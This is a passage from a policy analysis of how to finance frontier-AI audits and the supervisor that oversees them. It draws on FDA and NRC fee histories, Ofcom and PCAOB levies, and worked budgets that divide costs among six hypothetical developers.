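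Someone also has to approve the levy. Developers could use that power to keep the supervisor weak, and nobody would control the supervisor's spending if it approved its own levy. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The recent cuts show that such a body can shrink a supervisor it thinks is too large. Fixing the budget for three or four years would give inspectors more security and still allow regular review.

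General taxation lets the supervisor start work before there are any developers or auditors to charge. But specialists may not want to stay in a job that depends on next year's budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the supervisor from political changes and government salary caps. A non-profit financed by a levy could pay more than a ministry, though the SEC's cuts to board pay show that this protection is limited.

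### What happens when the supervisor is too small

A supervisor with very little money can still approve auditors, because checking application forms is cheap. It saves money by inspecting less. In the example, repeating only two model audits a year instead of 19 would save about $7.8 million, half the cost of supervision.

It would also cut the chance that any one audit is repeated from 20% to 2%, so the penalty needed to deter the careless auditor in the earlier example would rise from $500,000 to $5 million. Many evaluators couldn't pay that. The supervisor would have to rely on threatening to withdraw their approval, which is a weak threat while auditors are so scarce.

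A safer way to save money is for inspectors to read the auditor's records instead of repeating the tests. Three inspectors working for two weeks would cost about $63,000, compared with $457,000 for a repeat audit. The supervisor could review the records of half of the 96 model audits and repeat five audits for about $5.3 million in total. A review of the records would show whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but would be less likely to reveal a danger the auditor never tested for. The supervisor would therefore still need to repeat some audits, preferably those of the models with the most dangerous abilities.

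Weak supervision matters more when an audit has legal value. Under SB 813, a court can consider that a developer's audit followed one of the standards the agency identified, although this doesn't decide the case. Connecticut also lets companies use verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. If nobody inspects the audits, a developer could buy a lenient one and use it to defend itself against the people its model harmed. A state that can't yet afford inspections could delay this legal benefit until it can pay for them.

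## Moving from public and charitable money to fees

A legislature can make audits compulsory with one vote, but building up the auditors, inspectors and standards takes years. Until fees can cover the cost of that work, someone else has to pay part of it. For frontier AI, donors and governments currently share the cost with developers. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy on the industry could pay for many more auditors, though they find little evidence on how well alternatives to direct payment work.

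Two American regulators made a similar change in the 1990s, when drug review and nuclear licensing came to rely much more on fees. The regulators' published accounts show how this affected their budgets.

### Whether to subsidise the start

Suppose a new test for deceptive behaviour costs $2 million to develop and $100,000 to run. If the first audited developer had to pay for both, it would spend $2.1 million while its competitors later spent $100,000 each, so every developer would rather wait for another to go first. A grant that pays for developing the test removes this reason to wait.

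Fees also buy little while auditors are scarce, since much of the money would go into higher prices.

The opposing case is that developers should pay from the first day. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers create the risks and profit from the products. They cite a 1983 economic analysis by Shavell, which found that companies doing risky work know the most about its dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Developers can also afford the audits. The $61 million bill in the earlier examples would be 2% of six developers' combined revenue even if each earned only $500 million a year.

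Free audits also remove an incentive to save auditors' time. A developer that pays by the hour has a reason to hand over well-organised documents, and may hesitate to release a minor update that needs another full test.

The shared benefit of a new test is a good reason not to charge one developer for all of it. A levy on all the developers would spread the cost as well as public or charitable money would, so the shared benefit alone doesn't justify a subsidy. A subsidy makes the most sense while no law allows such a levy, and for work that developers shouldn't control, such as writing the standards. Most of the subsidy should therefore have an end date.

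### How fees came to pay for US drug review

In the late 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a new medicine in the United States, took a median of 29 months to approve one. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* describes how these delays led to fees. The FDA said it couldn't afford enough scientists, and estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer an average of $10 million.

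In the 1950s, the FDA rejected the idea of charging companies, according to its own history, but it later spent more than 20 years asking Congress for permission to do so. The drug companies resisted because they feared that the Treasury would keep the money. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, won them over by promising that the agency would aim to finish reviews within set times and that the fees would add to public funding rather than replace it. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in October 1992.

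The law backs up the second promise with conditions that must hold every year before the FDA can collect or spend the fees:

- Congress has to state the amount of the fees in that year's budget.
- Congress has to give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation.
- The FDA has to spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation.

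The last two conditions set an appropriation floor, a minimum level of public funding. If public money falls below it, the FDA also loses the fees, so a small budget cut could cost the agency over a billion dollars.

The Congressional Research Service's figures for the FDA's whole human drugs programme, which are not adjusted for inflation, show how the balance changed.

| Fiscal year | Public money | Fees | Fees as a share of the total |
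|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $215 million | $23 million | 10% |
| 1998 | $200 million | $63 million | 24% |
| 2003 | $274 million | $130 million | 32% |
| 2008 | $354 million | $327 million | 48% |
| 2013 | $439 million | $602 million | 58% |
| 2017 | $492 million | $837 million | 63% |

Public money fell by 7% between 1994 and 1998, even before adjusting for inflation, while fees nearly tripled. The programme does more than review new drugs, so the cuts may have affected work that the conditions didn't protect.

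The floor has also become low relative to the cost of drug review. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency had to spend at least $288 million of public money on drug review that year. It spent $399 million, so Congress could have cut that by 28% without breaking the rule. The programme cost $1.76 billion in total, and fees paid for 77% of it. Because the floor rises only with inflation, it guarantees public money for a smaller share of the programme as the programme grows.

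Since 2017 the FDA has aimed to raise 80% of its fee income from a yearly charge on each approved product and 20% from new applications. Before that, application fees were supposed to provide a third. The change made its income much steadier. In fiscal 2024, application fees were 25% below the estimate, but the yearly charges brought in more than expected, so total income was only 0.1% short. An AI supervisor that charged only for each audit would have no yearly charges to make up for lost fees in a year with few releases.

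The FDA also exempts many applicants from fees, including small companies submitting their first drug and companies developing drugs for rare diseases. In fiscal 2025, about 43% of applications, counted in full-fee equivalents, carried no fee. Other fee payers and the public cover the cost. An AI regime could similarly exempt small auditors from registration fees.

More money doesn't always bring more staff. The FDA's formula raises fees when the workload grows. The agency used money from this adjustment to create four reviewer posts at its main drug centre, but it had filled only one by the end of fiscal 2025.

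### Review times and drug safety

The FDA now aims to act on a standard application within 10 months and an urgent one within six. By September 2016 it had met or exceeded 10 of its 12 targets for applications submitted in fiscal 2015. The old 29 months aren't directly comparable with these targets, because they measured the time to approval, and the FDA can meet a target by rejecting a drug. Still, few people dispute that reviews became much faster. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), from the US health department, concludes that fees have helped shorten reviews and give patients more access to new products.

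Critics argue that faster reviews made drugs less safe, and they point to drugs recalled soon after approval (Vogt and Randall, 2002, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*). A few recalls can't settle the question, because some would have happened under slower reviews too. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) offers better evidence by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a serious new warning.

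Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, assessed the whole programme and reached a more favourable conclusion. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved well over 100,000 years of life, while the drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both studies could be right, since a programme can save lives overall and still produce some hurried decisions.

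The favourable result is harder to apply to AI. A slow drug review leaves sick people untreated, but a short delay to a new model mostly costs its developer sales. The deadline study is more relevant, and it suggests that deadlines may do more harm than the fees themselves. A legislature can charge AI developers fees without promising them a fast answer. The FDA's deadlines are also only targets, and a company can't start selling a drug just because the agency misses one. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the review is late.

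Another concern is the industry's influence over what the agency does with its fees. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains that the FDA and the companies negotiate the agency's goals every five years, and that Congress has generally accepted the agreements unchanged. Some critics worry that dependence on fees could affect the impartiality of the FDA's scientists. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fee laws to fewer rounds of review and a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the industry.

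The 1992 law let the FDA spend fees only on work up to its decision on a drug. In 2002, Congress let it also use fees to look for side effects in drugs already on sale, but only for the first three years after approval, which let the FDA double the number of people doing that work. Congress removed the three-year limit in 2007. An AI fee that covered only tests before release would leave a similar gap, because someone also has to check models after release and investigate incidents.

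### Nuclear licensing and the cost of going first

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, proposed in 1989 that fees cover about 100% of its salaries and expenses. A 1990 law then required it to recover roughly its whole budget through fees starting in 1991, except for money it received from a nuclear waste fund. By 1992 Congress had ordered a review of whether this placed an unfair burden on the companies paying the fees, according to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994).

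Congress later lowered the share. GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the share for 2001 at about 98%, and its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) put the share for 2003 at 94%. By 2008 it had fallen to 90%. The current law sets it at about 100% again, but only after excluding certain costs, including those of work on international exports and of exempting non-profit educational institutions.

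The law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to raise nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded amounts. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million, of which $152.6 million is excluded. The NRC expects to collect $188 million by charging for work on particular cases and $631 million in yearly fees, including $5.55 million from each of the 95 operating reactors.

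The NRC charges for most casework by the hour. The rate covers more than the reviewer's salary:

Hourly rate = (pay of staff who work on cases + programme support + agency overheads) ÷ hours they spend on cases

For 2026 the hourly rate is ($361.3 million + $115.3 million + $312.3 million) ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours), or about $337. More than half pays for support and overheads. The rate rose by almost 6% in a year even though the costs in the formula fell by 3%, because many staff had resigned and the overheads were spread over fewer staff hours. An AI supervisor that charged by the hour would have the same problem if developers hired away its inspectors.

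Hourly charges are hardest on companies with new designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that promotes nuclear power, argued that the NRC's rules suited conventional reactors, so the first applicants with new designs also had to pay for the time the agency spent working out how to regulate them, which would benefit later applicants. At almost $300 an hour, a new reactor application could cost tens of millions of dollars. World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel* also reports the think tank's objection that an agency that relies on applicants' fees struggles to hire and train staff before the applications arrive.

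In 2024 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to charge a lower hourly rate for advanced reactors. The rate took effect in October 2025, excludes overheads, and is now $154. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule* (2025) gives the example of an early site permit, which takes the NRC about 29,000 hours. In 2026 that permit would cost $9.8 million at the full rate and $4.5 million at the lower one. A company's initial high-level meetings with the NRC are free.

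The lower rate has not been in force long enough to show whether it leads to more reactors. Hogan Lovells' *Bill Eyes Eliminating NRC Fees for Advancing Fission and Fusion License* warns that if the NRC stopped charging fees altogether, its reviews would depend on yearly votes in Congress. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that campaigned for lower fees, accepts in *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform* (2023) that fees can make an industry bear the costs of its own regulation and that those who benefit should generally pay, but adds that the public also benefits from safety reviews.

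Frontier AI developers have a weaker claim to a discount than reactor start-ups. A reactor company may have nothing to sell until it gets a licence, while the largest AI developers already earn billions. But the argument about new methods still applies to them, because almost every frontier model is a new design. The public could pay for learning how to test for a new kind of danger, and the developer could pay for the hours spent auditing its own model.

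Following an executive order by President Trump, the NRC has also capped its charges for some kinds of review. It expects the caps to make bills predictable and push staff to work efficiently. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected to the proposal and pointed out that existing statutes limit the NRC's power to reduce fees. A cap on fees for AI audits would carry an extra risk, because an auditor that reached it halfway through a difficult investigation would have to work unpaid or stop.

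### Which costs to move first

Different costs of AI auditing should move to fees at different times. The table gives one possible order. Its thresholds are judgements, chosen to suit a regime with about six developers.

| Cost | Who pays at first | When to move it | Who pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time and compute for each audit | Donors and governments; developers supply free tokens | The law requires every large developer to have the audit, and three auditors without conflicts can do it | The audited developer, by the hour |
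| The supervisor's staff and inspections | Government or donors | At least five of the six developers have a legal duty to pay | All developers, through a yearly levy |
| Upkeep of existing tests | Donors and governments | One standard has lasted through a full year of audits | All developers, through the same levy |
| Standards, and research into new risks | Government, with some donations | Never | Government |

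Fees can cover the cost of auditors' time first, because that time is easy to record and to attribute to one developer. With three suitable auditors, the selector can still choose between two if one is busy. Funding can move to fees separately for each kind of risk, so developers could start paying for cyberattack tests while donors kept funding biological tests that only one or two organisations can run. The developer's money should still go through the supervisor or a pooled fund, which would also choose the auditor.

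Developers should not be charged for the supervisor's costs until the law requires them to pay, so that none can opt out. A threshold of five of the six developers would allow the levy to start even if one was challenging it in court.

The upkeep of tests can move from public and charitable money to fees once auditors have used the same standard long enough to know what it costs to maintain. A fee for a test that auditors replace every few months would be little more than a guess. Kalkar and colleagues also want auditors' duties to grow as methods mature.

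Money from outside the industry should keep paying for standards, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. A permanent mix of public and industry money can work for research. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

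Hourly charges suit the first few years, when nobody knows how long an audit should take. For some routine licences, the NRC charges a flat fee, calculated by multiplying its hourly rate by the average time the work took over five years. It checks the averages every two years. AI methods change too quickly for a five-year average, but two years of records might be enough for the simpler audits. If most of those audits took within 25% of their average time, the supervisor could set a flat fee for them and keep charging by the hour for new kinds of test.

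Triggers like these give developers a reason to delay. A company that lends engineers to a standards group could slow the group down to put off the levy. The law should also set a deadline for each move. If too few auditors had qualified by then, developers could start paying into the fund anyway, and the fund could use the money to train more auditors.

### The dates already in law

From the start of 2028, developers will pay for auditors' time in the Illinois audits, whether or not there are enough auditors. But those audits don't have to include model tests, so most of the work in the staffing example will still depend on voluntary payments, grants or government testers unless another law requires that work.

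California has until the same day to decide how it will approve auditors, so developers in Illinois may have to hire their first auditors before California has approved any. California isn't due to start charging auditors a registration fee until 2029, so for a year some audits will be compulsory but no fee will pay for supervising them.

| Year | Audit work | Supervision | Tests and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
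| 2027 | Grants, public money and voluntary payments | Start-up grant or public money | Grants and public money |
| 2028 | Developers pay for the Illinois audits; auditors record their hours | Start-up money continues | Grants and public money |
| 2029 | Developers pay for model tests where enough auditors exist | Levy begins, if a new law allows it | Levy takes over the upkeep of tests |
| 2030 | Flat fees for routine work | Levy | Public money for standards and new risks |

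This timetable needs a new law by 2028, because neither Illinois nor California has created a levy on developers to pay for supervision. Once such a law exists, a supervisor can start collecting fees quickly. The FDA gained the power to charge fees in October 1992 and collected its first ones within the same fiscal year. But it had taken the FDA more than two decades to get that power, so a cautious supervisor would secure start-up money to last well beyond 2029.

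### A reserve for a bad year

The FDA must keep enough unspent fee income to run the drug-review programme for 10 to 14 weeks. It raises the next year's fees if the reserve is likely to fall below 10 weeks and lowers them if it is likely to exceed 14. The minimum was eight weeks in 2023 and nine in 2024.

A supervisor of AI auditors would need a larger reserve because it would have few payers. The FDA collected yearly fees on almost 2,800 products in fiscal 2025. If six developers share a levy equally and one doesn't pay for a year, the supervisor loses almost nine weeks of income. If two don't pay, it loses 17 weeks. A reserve equal to 26 weeks of income would cover two missed payments and leave about two months for late payments from the other developers. A supervisor with fixed costs of $20 million a year would need a reserve of $10 million.

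This reserve doesn't have to cover audits that never take place, since spending on auditors' time and compute falls when developers release fewer models. A serious incident raises spending because it can require several unplanned investigations at once. Kalkar and colleagues' separate reserve for repeat audits and incidents would help in that case, because the supervisor couldn't spend it on ordinary salaries.

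Somebody has to fill the reserve before the levy begins. The FDA's fee programme started with nothing and held $36 million after five years, but it had a large public budget behind it, which a new AI supervisor might not have. A one-off grant suits this purpose because donors don't have to renew it. Donors could also lend the money and be repaid once the levy had filled the reserve.

### How transitions fail

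**Grants end before fees begin.** Suppose a donor funds an evaluator until the end of 2027, and its first fees arrive in mid-2028. With 40 staff at AVERI's cost per person, the evaluator would need about $9.2 million to cover those six months. If it can't find the money, its specialists will leave, probably for the companies they were about to audit, just as demand for them rises.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes the company behind llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on ordinary computers. The company's early investors gave it enough money to start but not to maintain the program indefinitely, and Hugging Face eventually took the company over. A small evaluator that ran out of money might similarly accept a takeover offer from a consulting firm with AI developers among its clients.

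Donors can reduce this risk by tying the end of a grant to the evaluator's fee income instead of a calendar date. They could pay the full grant until the evaluator had received fees for six months, then pay half for another year. This would cost more, and the evaluator might be slow to look for fees while the grant lasted, so the agreement would still need a final date.

**Governments withdraw public money once fees arrive.** A finance ministry looking for savings will notice an agency's new income. The FDA's experience suggests that a minimum level of public funding helps, but that it should rise with the workload as well as with prices. For example, a legislature could promise to pay at least a quarter of the total cost of supervision and methods, so that public money would grow with the regime.

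The supervisor should be able to keep collecting the levy if public funding falls below the floor, and the legislature should have to vote openly to lower its own contribution. The FDA loses its industry fees in that situation, but drug companies would lobby Congress to restore the funding because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA finishes its review. AI developers can mostly release their models without an audit, so some of them might welcome a budget cut that also ended their fees.

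An expiry date causes a similar problem. The FDA's power to charge for drug reviews ends on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies, is urging renewal because slower reviews would hurt its members (BIO, 2026). Developers that disliked AI audits could instead wait for the fee to expire. The law should make the levy permanent and require a regular public review of its size.

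**Auditors come to depend on two or three payers.** If one American nuclear reactor closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the yearly fee for each of the other 94 would rise by about 1%. If one of six AI developers left a scheme funded the same way, the fee for each of the other five would rise by 20%, and any of them could then threaten to leave as well or ask for a more lenient regime in return for staying.

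When a few companies release most of the models, charging by the audit makes auditors more dependent on those companies. Suppose three developers account for 16 of the year's 24 releases. They would pay two-thirds of the audit fees, and auditors would have good reason to keep them happy. A yearly levy for the fixed costs or a permanent contribution of public money would weaken that dependence.

A pooled fund prevents any single developer from becoming an auditor's main customer, but the fund then becomes the main customer. An auditor that disagreed with the fund's managers about a model could lose all its work at once. Donors or public bodies that don't assign audits should therefore continue to provide some grants for new tests after fees begin.

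## A worked budget and the setting of fees

Before a legislature can set a levy, it needs to know how much the levy has to raise. The budget below combines the earlier estimates for an invented regime with six developers. Every input is an assumption:

- Full coverage means 96 model audits a year and takes 90 FTE of audit work, the result of the earlier staffing formula.
- Another 27 FTE develop tests and manage the work, however many audits there are.
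- Each FTE costs $500,000 a year.
- Compute costs $100,000 per model audit.
- The supervisor costs $12 million a year.

The staff and compute costs are rounded up from AVERI's $460,000 per person and the earlier $81,000 per model audit, because people who test models probably cost more than people who write about policy, and token bills tend to grow. The $12 million would cover the supervisor's 15 staff, reviews of half the audits' records and five repeat audits. Without the rounding, full coverage would cost about $73 million instead of $80 million.

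### Cost per audit in each phase

In the start-up phase, suppose each developer has one release tested for four kinds of risk, which makes 24 audits.

1. The audits take 90 × 24 ÷ 96 = 22.5 FTE, which cost $11.25 million.
2. The 27 people on methods and management cost $13.5 million.
3. Compute costs 24 × $100,000 = $2.4 million.
4. With the supervisor's $12 million, the total is $39.15 million, or $1.63 million per audit.

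The same steps give the other two phases.

| | Start-up | Growth | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits a year | 24 | 58 | 96 |
| Audit staff | $11.3 million | $27.2 million | $45.0 million |
| Methods and management | $13.5 million | $13.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Compute | $2.4 million | $5.8 million | $9.6 million |
| Supervisor | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Total | $39.2 million | $58.5 million | $80.1 million |
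| Cost per audit | $1.63 million | $1.01 million | $0.83 million |

The total cost of *n* audits is $25.5 million + *n* × $568,750. Each additional audit always costs about $569,000, but in the start-up phase the fixed costs add more than $1 million to the average cost per audit. A developer that pays the average cost to have one release tested for four risks would pay $6.5 million in the start-up phase and $3.3 million in the mature phase.

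The start-up total is probably a little low because the budget reduces all audit work in proportion to the number of model audits. Some of the 90 FTE are for organisational audits, which don't depend on how many models a developer releases. If all six developers had an organisational audit from the first year, the total would rise by about $4 million.

The budget also omits two of the five cost lines, secure access and the developers' own staff time. Secure access could add about $2 million a year in the mature phase if each of 24 releases needed the $84,000 of legal work and code review estimated earlier. Staff time could add $15 million a year, for 30 people, if developers' employees spent one day helping for every three days of audit work. Developers would bear this staff cost under any scheme, so it matters when they compare a levy with the total cost of being audited.

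### If compute or staff costs more

The next table shows the total if compute costs $400,000 per audit, and if both the audit work and the fixed work need twice as many people.

| Change to the budget | Start-up | Growth | Mature | Mature cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $39 million | $58 million | $80 million | $0.83 million |
| Compute at $400,000 per audit | $46 million | $76 million | $109 million | $1.13 million |
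| Twice the staff | $64 million | $99 million | $139 million | $1.44 million |
| Both | $71 million | $117 million | $167 million | $1.74 million |

In every phase, doubling the staff costs more than quadrupling the compute. But the compute estimate could become outdated sooner. If the cost of running the best models tripled each year, which is the lower of the trends Gundlach and colleagues found, a $100,000 compute cost would rise to $400,000 in about 15 months. A law that set the levy as a dollar amount would then leave a mature regime almost $29 million short. It would be safer for the law to set the formula and let the supervisor recalculate the amount every year.

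The regime might not find enough staff at any salary. Twice the staff would be 234 people, more than four times as many as METR employs full time, so audits might go undone even with money left over.

### Who pays in each phase

Taxpayers, donors and developers can share the bill in many ways. The three schemes below use invented rules:

- Under direct payment, developers buy the audits and taxpayers fund the supervisor. Donors pay for methods and management in the start-up phase and for half of this in the growth phase. Auditors later recover the whole cost through their fees.
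- Under a pooled fund, developers pay half the cost of the audits at first and donors pay the other half. Developers pay all of it from the growth phase. Taxpayers and donors split the fixed costs equally at first. In the growth phase developers pay half of the fixed costs, and taxpayers and donors a quarter each. In the mature phase developers pay three-quarters and taxpayers a quarter.
- Under mainly public finance, developers supply the compute and taxpayers pay for nearly everything else. Donors cover half of methods and management in the start-up phase.

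| Scheme and payer | Start-up | Growth | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment: taxpayers | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Direct payment: donors | $13.5 million | $6.8 million | $0 |
| Direct payment: developers | $13.7 million | $39.7 million | $68.1 million |
| Pooled fund: taxpayers | $12.8 million | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Pooled fund: donors | $19.6 million | $6.4 million | $0 |
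| Pooled fund: developers | $6.8 million | $45.7 million | $73.7 million |
| Public finance: taxpayers | $30.0 million | $52.7 million | $70.5 million |
| Public finance: donors | $6.8 million | $0 | $0 |
| Public finance: developers | $2.4 million | $5.8 million | $9.6 million |

In the mature phase, developers pay only about $6 million more under the pooled fund than under direct payment. A developer that objects to the cost of a pooled fund is therefore probably more worried about losing its choice of auditor than about the money.

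The pooled fund relies most on donors at the start. Its $19.6 million a year looks possible after METR's recent fundraising, but the money would have to come from the same few foundations that already support most evaluators. Under public finance, the government's annual cost once the system matures would be about 70% of the $100 million that the draft House bill implies for all of CAISI, which also has other work to do.

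Direct payment also leaves auditors with very few clients. Brundage and colleagues call revenue from a client "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, but they don't know where to set the threshold for AI. An auditor that works only for these six developers must earn at least a sixth of its income, about 17%, from at least one of them. A threshold below that would disqualify every specialist firm and leave the work to large firms with other business.

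### Who carries a shortfall

Suppose the mature regime costs $8 million, or 10%, more than planned. Under direct payment, the developer covers the extra cost if it pays the auditor by the hour. If it pays a fixed fee, the auditor must absorb the cost or do less work. None of the developer's fees go to the supervisor, so taxpayers still have to cover any overrun in the supervisor's own costs.

If a pooled fund has a legal levy, it can recover a shortfall from developers the next year. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, does this with the fees that pay for its supervision of online platforms, carrying any surplus or deficit into the next year's calculation, according to its *Online safety fees* (2025). The fund still needs a reserve to keep working until the money arrives. A voluntary fund can't make anyone cover a shortfall, so its auditors would lose contracts.

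Under public finance, the agency has to ask the legislature for more money or do less. At $569,000 each, $8 million would pay for 14 model audits. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could release the models those audits would have covered without a finished evaluation. Khan identified this weakness in her analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The public would then bear the risk, which would not appear in any budget.

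A levy can also fall short for political reasons. Companies fund the PCAOB, but the White House budget office treats its budget as subject to sequestration, the automatic cuts that Congress created in 2011. In its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the SEC puts the amount withheld for 2026 at 5.7%, or $20.6 million. In 2026 the PCAOB can spend the $22.8 million withheld in 2025, so for an established body the rule mostly delays the money. A new supervisor would have no money withheld from the previous year to draw on. At the same rate, a supervisor with a $12 million budget would have $684,000 less to spend in its first year, which is more than the cost of one inspector.

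### Dividing the bill among six developers

Suppose six developers, A to F, have to pay the whole $80.1 million mature bill. Their yearly revenues are $70 billion, $65 billion, $20 billion, $5 billion, $1 billion and $0.4 billion. In the same order, they use 50, 40, 40, 15, 5 and 10 units of training compute, and have 24, 24, 20, 12, 8 and 8 model audits. F trains larger models than its revenue would suggest, as a well-funded start-up might.

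The last column combines two of the methods. It divides the $25.5 million of fixed costs by revenue and charges $568,750 for each audit.

| Developer (revenue) | Equal shares | By revenue | By training compute | Per audit | Two-part fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($70 billion) | $13.4 million | $34.7 million | $25.0 million | $20.0 million | $24.7 million |
| B ($65 billion) | $13.4 million | $32.3 million | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | $23.9 million |
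| C ($20 billion) | $13.4 million | $9.9 million | $20.0 million | $16.7 million | $14.5 million |
| D ($5 billion) | $13.4 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $10.0 million | $7.6 million |
| E ($1 billion) | $13.4 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $6.7 million | $4.7 million |
| F ($0.4 billion) | $13.4 million | $0.2 million | $5.0 million | $6.7 million | $4.6 million |

An equal share is trivial for A, at 0.02% of its revenue, but takes 3.3% of F's. For that money F could hire 27 people at the budget's rate. A revenue charge costs every developer about 0.05% of revenue. (The AI Assessment Fund's rate is also 0.05%, but of capital spending, and the DSA's limit is 0.05% of net income. The three figures have nothing to do with one another.)

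Ofcom's fees show that a revenue charge can work. Ofcom divides its costs by the total revenue of all the companies that must pay, then charges each company the resulting percentage of its revenue. Mondaq's *Paying The Price Of Online Safety* reports that Ofcom expected the rate to be 0.02–0.03%. More than 40 companies submitted notifications for the first year, and Ofcom sent invoices in October 2026.

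The revenue charge would make the AI supervisor dependent on two companies, A and B, which would pay 84% of the bill but receive only half the audits. If A left, its 24 audits would no longer be needed, but the rate for the other companies would still rise from 0.050% to 0.073%.

Revenue figures also arrive late. Ofcom bases its 2026 invoices on 2024 revenue, which makes little difference to a company with stable revenue. But if F's revenue tripled every year, it would be earning $3.6 billion a year by the time it paid a charge based on $0.4 billion. The supervisor could use the latest quarter's revenue instead and correct the charge once the accounts were final.

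Charging per audit makes each developer pay for the work it causes, but it gives the supervisor an unsteady income. If the supervisor set the fee at $834,000 expecting 96 audits, and developers needed only 72, it would collect $60.1 million and spend $66.5 million. The FDA has had this problem with drug applications. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Push Higher In FY 2024, While Biosimilar Fees Race Downward*, a sharp drop in fee-paying applications in 2022 helped raise fees by nearly 25% two years later. Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase* explains that the agency then used a ten-year average of applications to limit the next increase, but frontier AI has no ten-year record to average.

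The two-part fee avoids most of this instability, because a year with few releases cuts the supervisor's income and spending by the same amount. The FDA also charges in two parts. For fiscal 2027 it will charge $4.6 million for an application with clinical data and a yearly programme fee of $416,857, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. For frontier AI, a two-part fee looks like the best of the five options if it protects small developers. Without that protection, F would still pay 1.2% of its revenue. If the law capped the charge at 0.5% of revenue, F would pay $2 million, and the others would pay about 3.5% more to cover the remaining $2.6 million.

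### Exemptions for small developers

The cost of an exemption depends on the method. Exempting F adds $2.7 million to each of the other developers' bills under equal shares, but $0.2 million to all of their bills combined under the revenue charge.

Most existing fees exempt small payers. Companies generally pay nothing towards the PCAOB if their shares are worth $75 million or less, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. Ofcom charges only companies with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from the services it regulates, and exempts those that earn less than £10 million from UK users. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), agreed to the £250 million threshold with small services in mind.

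A threshold gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. With equal shares and a threshold of $500 million, a developer that earned one more dollar could owe $13 million. The law could avoid this sudden jump by leaving the first $500 million of every developer's revenue out of the calculation. F would then pay nothing, E would pay about $250,000, and the rate would rise only from 0.0496% to 0.0505%.

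A developer that is exempt from fees should still be audited. F's eight audits would cost $4.6 million whether or not F paid for them, and its models could be as dangerous as A's. A university or non-profit that trained a frontier model could have an even stronger claim to free audits.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would tie audit requirements to company size. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Only a "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period, would need six-monthly assessments of whether its safety measures are good enough.

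The bill requires deeper assessments only for developers with both high revenue and high spending. E earns $1 billion a year and would probably have earned at most $3 billion in three years, so it would be exempt even if investors had given it $30 billion to train models. Revenue is a sensible measure of a developer's ability to pay, but a poor guide to whether its models need testing. The bill could instead cover developers that meet either condition.

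### How developers could reduce their charge

Equal shares would give developers an incentive to merge, since two companies that combined would save a total of about $11 million a year. That saving wouldn't persuade anyone to merge on its own, but it would be odd for a safety fee to reward mergers.

A revenue charge gives a developer a reason to book its income elsewhere. For example, it could include its model free in an office software subscription and attribute the whole price to the software. Ofcom's rules address this by counting revenue that other companies in the same group earn from regulated services. Income from an unregulated product may also count if the company wouldn't have earned it without the regulated one. Mondaq notes that there is little guidance on dividing such income on a "just and reasonable" basis. Even in the first year, Ofcom had to send some companies formal demands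 for more information. With six payers, a supervisor of AI auditors could examine every return, but it would need an accountant as well as AI specialists.

A company can reduce its profit more easily than its revenue. Meta and TikTok complained that the DSA fee exempted loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. They won their case over the method of counting users. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) calls that method an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee. A law that bases fees on training compute should therefore specify how to count it, or at least who may decide.

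Training compute is hard to count. A developer could start from an older model, or train a small model on a large one's answers, and report only the last stage. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and any later changes. But if a fee used the same definition, a company that made small changes to someone else's open-weight model might have to pay for computing it never did. The bill also lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so it could stop covering efficient developers even as their models improved.

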